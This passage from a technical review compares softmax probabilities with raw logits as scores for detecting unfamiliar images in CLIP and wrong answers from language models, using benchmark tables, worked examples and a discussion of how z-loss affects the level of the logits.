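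The paper also proves that softmax cannot raise the share of unfamiliar images accepted if τ exceeds a certain bound. The researchers estimate this bound at 0.65 for 100 ImageNet classes, well below 1, but they round the MCM threshold to 0.011. A threshold of 0.0106 would put the bound at 1.05. The measurements in the table are stronger evidence. They compare MCM with the largest cosine, averaged over four sets of unfamiliar images, mostly plants, scenes and textures. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images accepted.

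| Known classes | FPR95, largest cosine | FPR95, MCM | AUROC, largest cosine | AUROC, MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 0.07% | 0.08% | 99.98% | 99.89% |
| Food | 2.37% | 1.86% | 99.28% | 99.43% |
| Pet breeds | 0.14% | 1.70% | 99.95% | 99.62% |
| 10 ImageNet classes | 2.22% | 0.33% | 99.46% | 99.78% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 13.93% | 2.60% | 97.71% | 99.32% |
| All of ImageNet | 69.08% | 42.74% | 83.59% | 90.77% |

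Pet breeds are the clearest exception. A photograph of a dog matches the captions for many breeds, which raises the average match and so lowers the MCM score. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) likewise reports that the largest similarity works well as a score after fine-tuning, particularly when the known classes are closely related. But for another CLIP-based detector, *Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) found that softmax lowered mean FPR95 from 63.8% to 32.8%.

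Ming and colleagues also trained an ordinary classification layer on CLIP's frozen image features, using ImageNet labels. With that layer, the unnormalized score was again better, with an FPR95 of 35.9% for energy (L) and 59.9% for MSP. The image features were the same, so whether softmax helps must depend on how the logits are computed.

### The gap below the top logit

Liang and colleagues replied in 2025 that softmax hides useful differences among the other logits. Their LogitGap score subtracts the average of the runners-up directly:

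LogitGap = z_(1) − (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j=2}^{N} z_(j),

where z_(j) is the j-th largest logit. N is normally 20% of the number of classes, because the logits of very unlikely classes are similar for familiar and unfamiliar images and mostly add noise. A second version chooses N using at most 100 familiar images and artificial unfamiliar ones.

Here are three made-up images in a four-class problem, scored on the cosines with τ = 1:

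| Image | Cosines | Largest | MCM | LogitGap, N = 4 | LogitGap, N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.26, 0.20, 0.14, 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.2704 | 0.107 | 0.06 |
| Unfamiliar A | 0.27, 0.26, 0.24, 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.2550 | 0.027 | 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar B | 0.26, 0.25, 0.11, 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.2701 | 0.107 | 0.01 |

The largest cosine ranks image A as the most familiar. MCM corrects this, but neither MCM nor LogitGap with all four classes clearly separates image B from the familiar image. Only the gap to the second class does. But a familiar husky would also have a small gap if the classifier included a malamute class, so N should not be too small. With 100 ImageNet classes, setting N to between 20% and 50% of the number of classes worked best.

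The next table gives results for CLIP without fine-tuning. The first two rows are averages over three sets of new object classes: NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD.

| Known / unfamiliar | FPR95, MaxLogit | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, LogitGap | AUROC, MaxLogit | AUROC, MCM | AUROC, LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet / new objects | 77.5% | 78.8% | 75.2% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 79.2% |
| 100 classes / new objects | 46.7% | 49.9% | 44.2% | 90.1% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
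| 10 classes / 20 similar ones | 8.4% | 6.4% | 3.8% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| 20 classes / 10 similar ones | 20.2% | 22.6% | 14.0% | 97.3% | 97.2% | 98.1% |

MaxLogit and MCM perform almost equally here, whereas Ming and colleagues found a 26-point difference in FPR95 on ImageNet. The most obvious reason is that the test images differ. Scenes and textures may match every caption about equally, but a new kind of animal will match the captions for similar animals better than the caption for a truck.

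LogitGap's advantage over MCM probably has little to do with avoiding softmax. With N = K, it ranks images by z_max − z̄, as MCM does at high temperature. Liang and colleagues prove that LogitGap is at least as good as MCM when τ exceeds 2(K − 1), but at such temperatures the two rankings are almost identical. The gain more plausibly comes from leaving out the unlikely classes. Part of it may also come from how Liang and colleagues ran MCM. In the last row they report an FPR95 of 22.6% for MCM, while Ming and colleagues reported 12.9% for the same pair of class lists, slightly better than LogitGap's 14.0%.

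LogitGap also did well with the CIFAR-10 network described earlier, whose mean logit is higher for unfamiliar images. LogitGap's average FPR95 was 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for MSP and 48.2% for MaxLogit.

### Several right words

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a logit for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes, most current models normalize the feature vector h just before computing the logits. The original length of h therefore has little effect on them.

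Users of language models mostly want to know whether an answer is correct, and a familiar topic does not guarantee that. The top probability is a poor guide to correctness because several continuations can be right at once. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 2 is asked to name a president. The model can name many, and the most likely first word, "Barack", gets a probability of only 0.377. When asked about the future of the universe, the model gives its first word a very high probability, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the model having learned only one hypothesis.

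Training produces this spread of probability. If one training text contains the answer "Barack" and another contains "George", training on each raises the probability of its answer and lowers that of the other. The same happens with wording, since the same opinion can begin with many different words. An image classifier spreads probability when two classes look alike, but a language model does so even if it has learned every answer perfectly.

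### Logits as evidence

Ma and colleagues propose using the size of the logits to distinguish a model that knows several answers from one that knows none. Their method, LogTokU, takes the m largest logits, α_1 to α_m, and treats them as amounts of evidence in a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. With α_0 as their sum, the method computes two kinds of uncertainty:

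AU = −Σ_k (α_k/α_0) · (ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α_0 + 1))

EU = m / Σ_k (α_k + 1)

The digamma function ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is high when the evidence is spread evenly. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is meant to measure missing knowledge. It equals 1/(1 + ᾱ), where ᾱ is the mean of the m logits, so with m = 1 it ranks tokens as MaxLogit does. A token's reliability is 1/(AU · EU), and the response's score is the average reliability of its least reliable tokens.

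With two logits, the formulas give:

| Logits | Softmax over the two | AU | EU | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 28 | 88%, 12% | 0.68 | 0.033 | 44 |
| 20, 18 | 88%, 12% | 0.68 | 0.050 | 29 |
| 30, 10 | over 99.99%, under 0.01% | 0.55 | 0.048 | 38 |

The first two rows have the same probabilities, and only EU separates them. The third row shows a weakness of the formulas. The model is practically certain of one token, but the low second logit pulls down the mean, so the token gets a lower reliability than the 88% token in the first row. AU changes little because it uses the ratio of the logits, while softmax uses their difference.

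Ma and colleagues tested LogTokU on six Llama models using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They counted an answer as correct if it scored high enough on an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. The AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers averaged 73.0% for LogTokU, 67.5% for the entropy of the token probabilities and 64.8% for the probability of the chosen token. LogTokU beat entropy on every model, by 2.4 to 7.5 percentage points. The main comparison does not include the plain largest logit or EU alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the level of the logits.

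In a second test, the models labelled the emotions in tweets, and a tweet could have more than one. Under LogTokU, a model offered a second label only when EU was low. A correct second label gained a point, and a wrong one could lose a point. LogTokU had the best normalized score on all six models, by 1.6 to 11.4 points. However, the comparison rules were odd, because one offered a second label when the top probability was high and another when entropy was high, which usually means the top probability is low.

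*INSIGHT* (2025) includes the maximum-logit score among the uncertainty measures for deciding when a robot should ask for help. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies the score to models whose logits are unavailable, by training a second model to reproduce their answers and using its logits instead. The answers alone do not determine how high the second model's logits should be, so the level of those logits may reflect the second model's training more than the first model's knowledge.

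### Detecting wrong answers

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Semantic entropy, a common method for detecting errors, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, whether they are right or wrong. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, report that in some datasets nearly half of these unanimous answers are wrong. Their score keeps the grouping but uses the average negative logit of the tokens in the answers.

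| Model | Questions | All, semantic entropy | All, Semantic Energy | Unanimous, semantic entropy | Unanimous, Semantic Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 71.6% | 76.1% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | English | 69.6% | 74.8% | 50.0% | 62.1% |
| ERNIE-21B | Chinese | 77.4% | 80.2% | 50.0% | 58.9% |
| ERNIE-21B | English | 75.1% | 81.0% | 50.0% | 65.8% |

The figures are AUROCs. On unanimous answers, semantic entropy must score 50%, because it gives them all the same value. Almost any measure of token confidence could improve on that, including the average log-probability, which these tables leave out. The results show that token-level confidence helps, but not that it has to be unnormalized.

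A fairer test scores the same tokens with and without softmax. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) ranks scientific hypotheses this way, using −log p_k as one score and −z_k as the other. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) compares MSP and the maximum logit on multiple-choice questions and finds that both help predict whether an answer is right.

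That paper also lets the models abstain when the chosen score is below a threshold. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points, with c set to 1 or 2. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 67% for c = 2. One could compare a well-calibrated probability with these figures directly, but a logit is not a probability, so its threshold has to be set using questions with known answers.

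*UT-ACA* (2026) found that two logit statistics were poor detectors of unreliable tokens from Llama-3.1-8B. The spread of the ten largest logits gave a mean accuracy of 57.4% and detected only 35.7% of the unreliable tokens. The gap between the top logits performed close to chance. A detector trained on the model's hidden features reached 70.9%. But adding a constant to every logit changes neither the spread nor the gap, so these results don't show whether the overall level of the logits is useful.

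### Whether the level is arbitrary

A score that uses the overall level of the logits assumes that this level is informative, but the training loss does not depend on it. Ma and colleagues accept that logits of (20, 18) and (30, 28) give the same probabilities. They rewrite cross-entropy as a loss used for evidence-based classifiers plus a remainder, which they interpret as a penalty on large logits. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because adding a constant to every logit changes the two parts by equal and opposite amounts and leaves the total unchanged.

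The mean logit usually stays near zero in image classifiers, but Adam can push it far from zero in language models. Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, measured the mean logit in seven small language models. The table gives the 99th percentile of its absolute value and how far L lies from the logarithm of the vocabulary size (about 10.8). The typical distance is a root mean square calculated from Kim's average penalties.

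| Model | Mean logit, 99th percentile | Distance of L, typical | Distance of L, 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 100 | 63 | 110 |
| GPT-2 | 264 | 110 | 263 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 274 | 102 | 272 |
| GPT-2 Large | 8 | 3 | 13 |
| Pythia-160M | 757 | 770 | 786 |
| Pythia-410M | 7 | 12 | 20 |
| Pythia-1B | 3 | 8 | 17 |

A large shift is harmless if it is the same everywhere. In Pythia-160M, the typical and extreme distances are nearly equal, so most of the shift must be constant, but in GPT-2 they differ by more than 150. When Kim subtracted the mean output vector from every output vector, the extreme distance in GPT-2 fell from 263 to 21, and the quality of the predictions did not change. MaxLogit in the original GPT-2 would therefore mostly measure a shift that does not affect which words the model chooses. The shift could still be related to errors, but Kim did not test this.

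### The effect of z-loss

Some developers control the level during training with z-loss, which adds λL² to the loss. *OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open language model, uses the common value λ = 0.0001. With this value, at L = 10, raising all the logits by 1 adds only about 0.002 to the loss. But cross-entropy doesn't change when all the logits shift equally, so even this small penalty can gradually remove a shift.

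If z-loss made L exactly zero for every token, MaxLogit would add no information to MSP, and LogTokU would fail because no logit could be above zero and count as evidence. The 2026 version for hidden models replaces negative logits with zero, so EU would be 1 for every token.

Kim trained GPT-2 for a further 4,800 steps. With cross-entropy alone, L was typically 34 from its target and 247 at the extreme. With z-loss, these distances were 5 and 22. Kim set the target at 10.8 instead of the usual zero, but the value of a fixed target does not affect rankings. The remaining variation in L could still affect them, because log MSP can only range from −10.8 to 0 with GPT-2's vocabulary. A model trained with z-loss from the start might have less variation. These results are measurements of L, though, and no published study seems to have compared how well MaxLogit and MSP detect wrong answers in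 models trained with and without z-loss.

According to *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Baichuan 2 penalizes the square of the largest logit, which pushes MaxLogit itself towards zero. Gemma 2 replaces each logit z with 30 · tanh(z/30), so no logit can exceed 30. This function always increases with z, so it does not change how MaxLogit ranks tokens, but it squeezes high values together. For example, a raw logit of 60 becomes 28.9 and one of 90 becomes 29.9.

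The training recipe alone is not enough to determine how much L varies. The OLMo 2 developers found that two implementations of z-loss computed the same loss but different gradients, so the developers restarted part of their training as a precaution. Anyone with an open model can easily measure L on questions with known answers and compare the AUROC of the logits with that of the log-probabilities. If L hardly varies, the two AUROCs will be almost the same. If L varies a lot but the logits do no better, the level of the logits adds nothing useful in that model.
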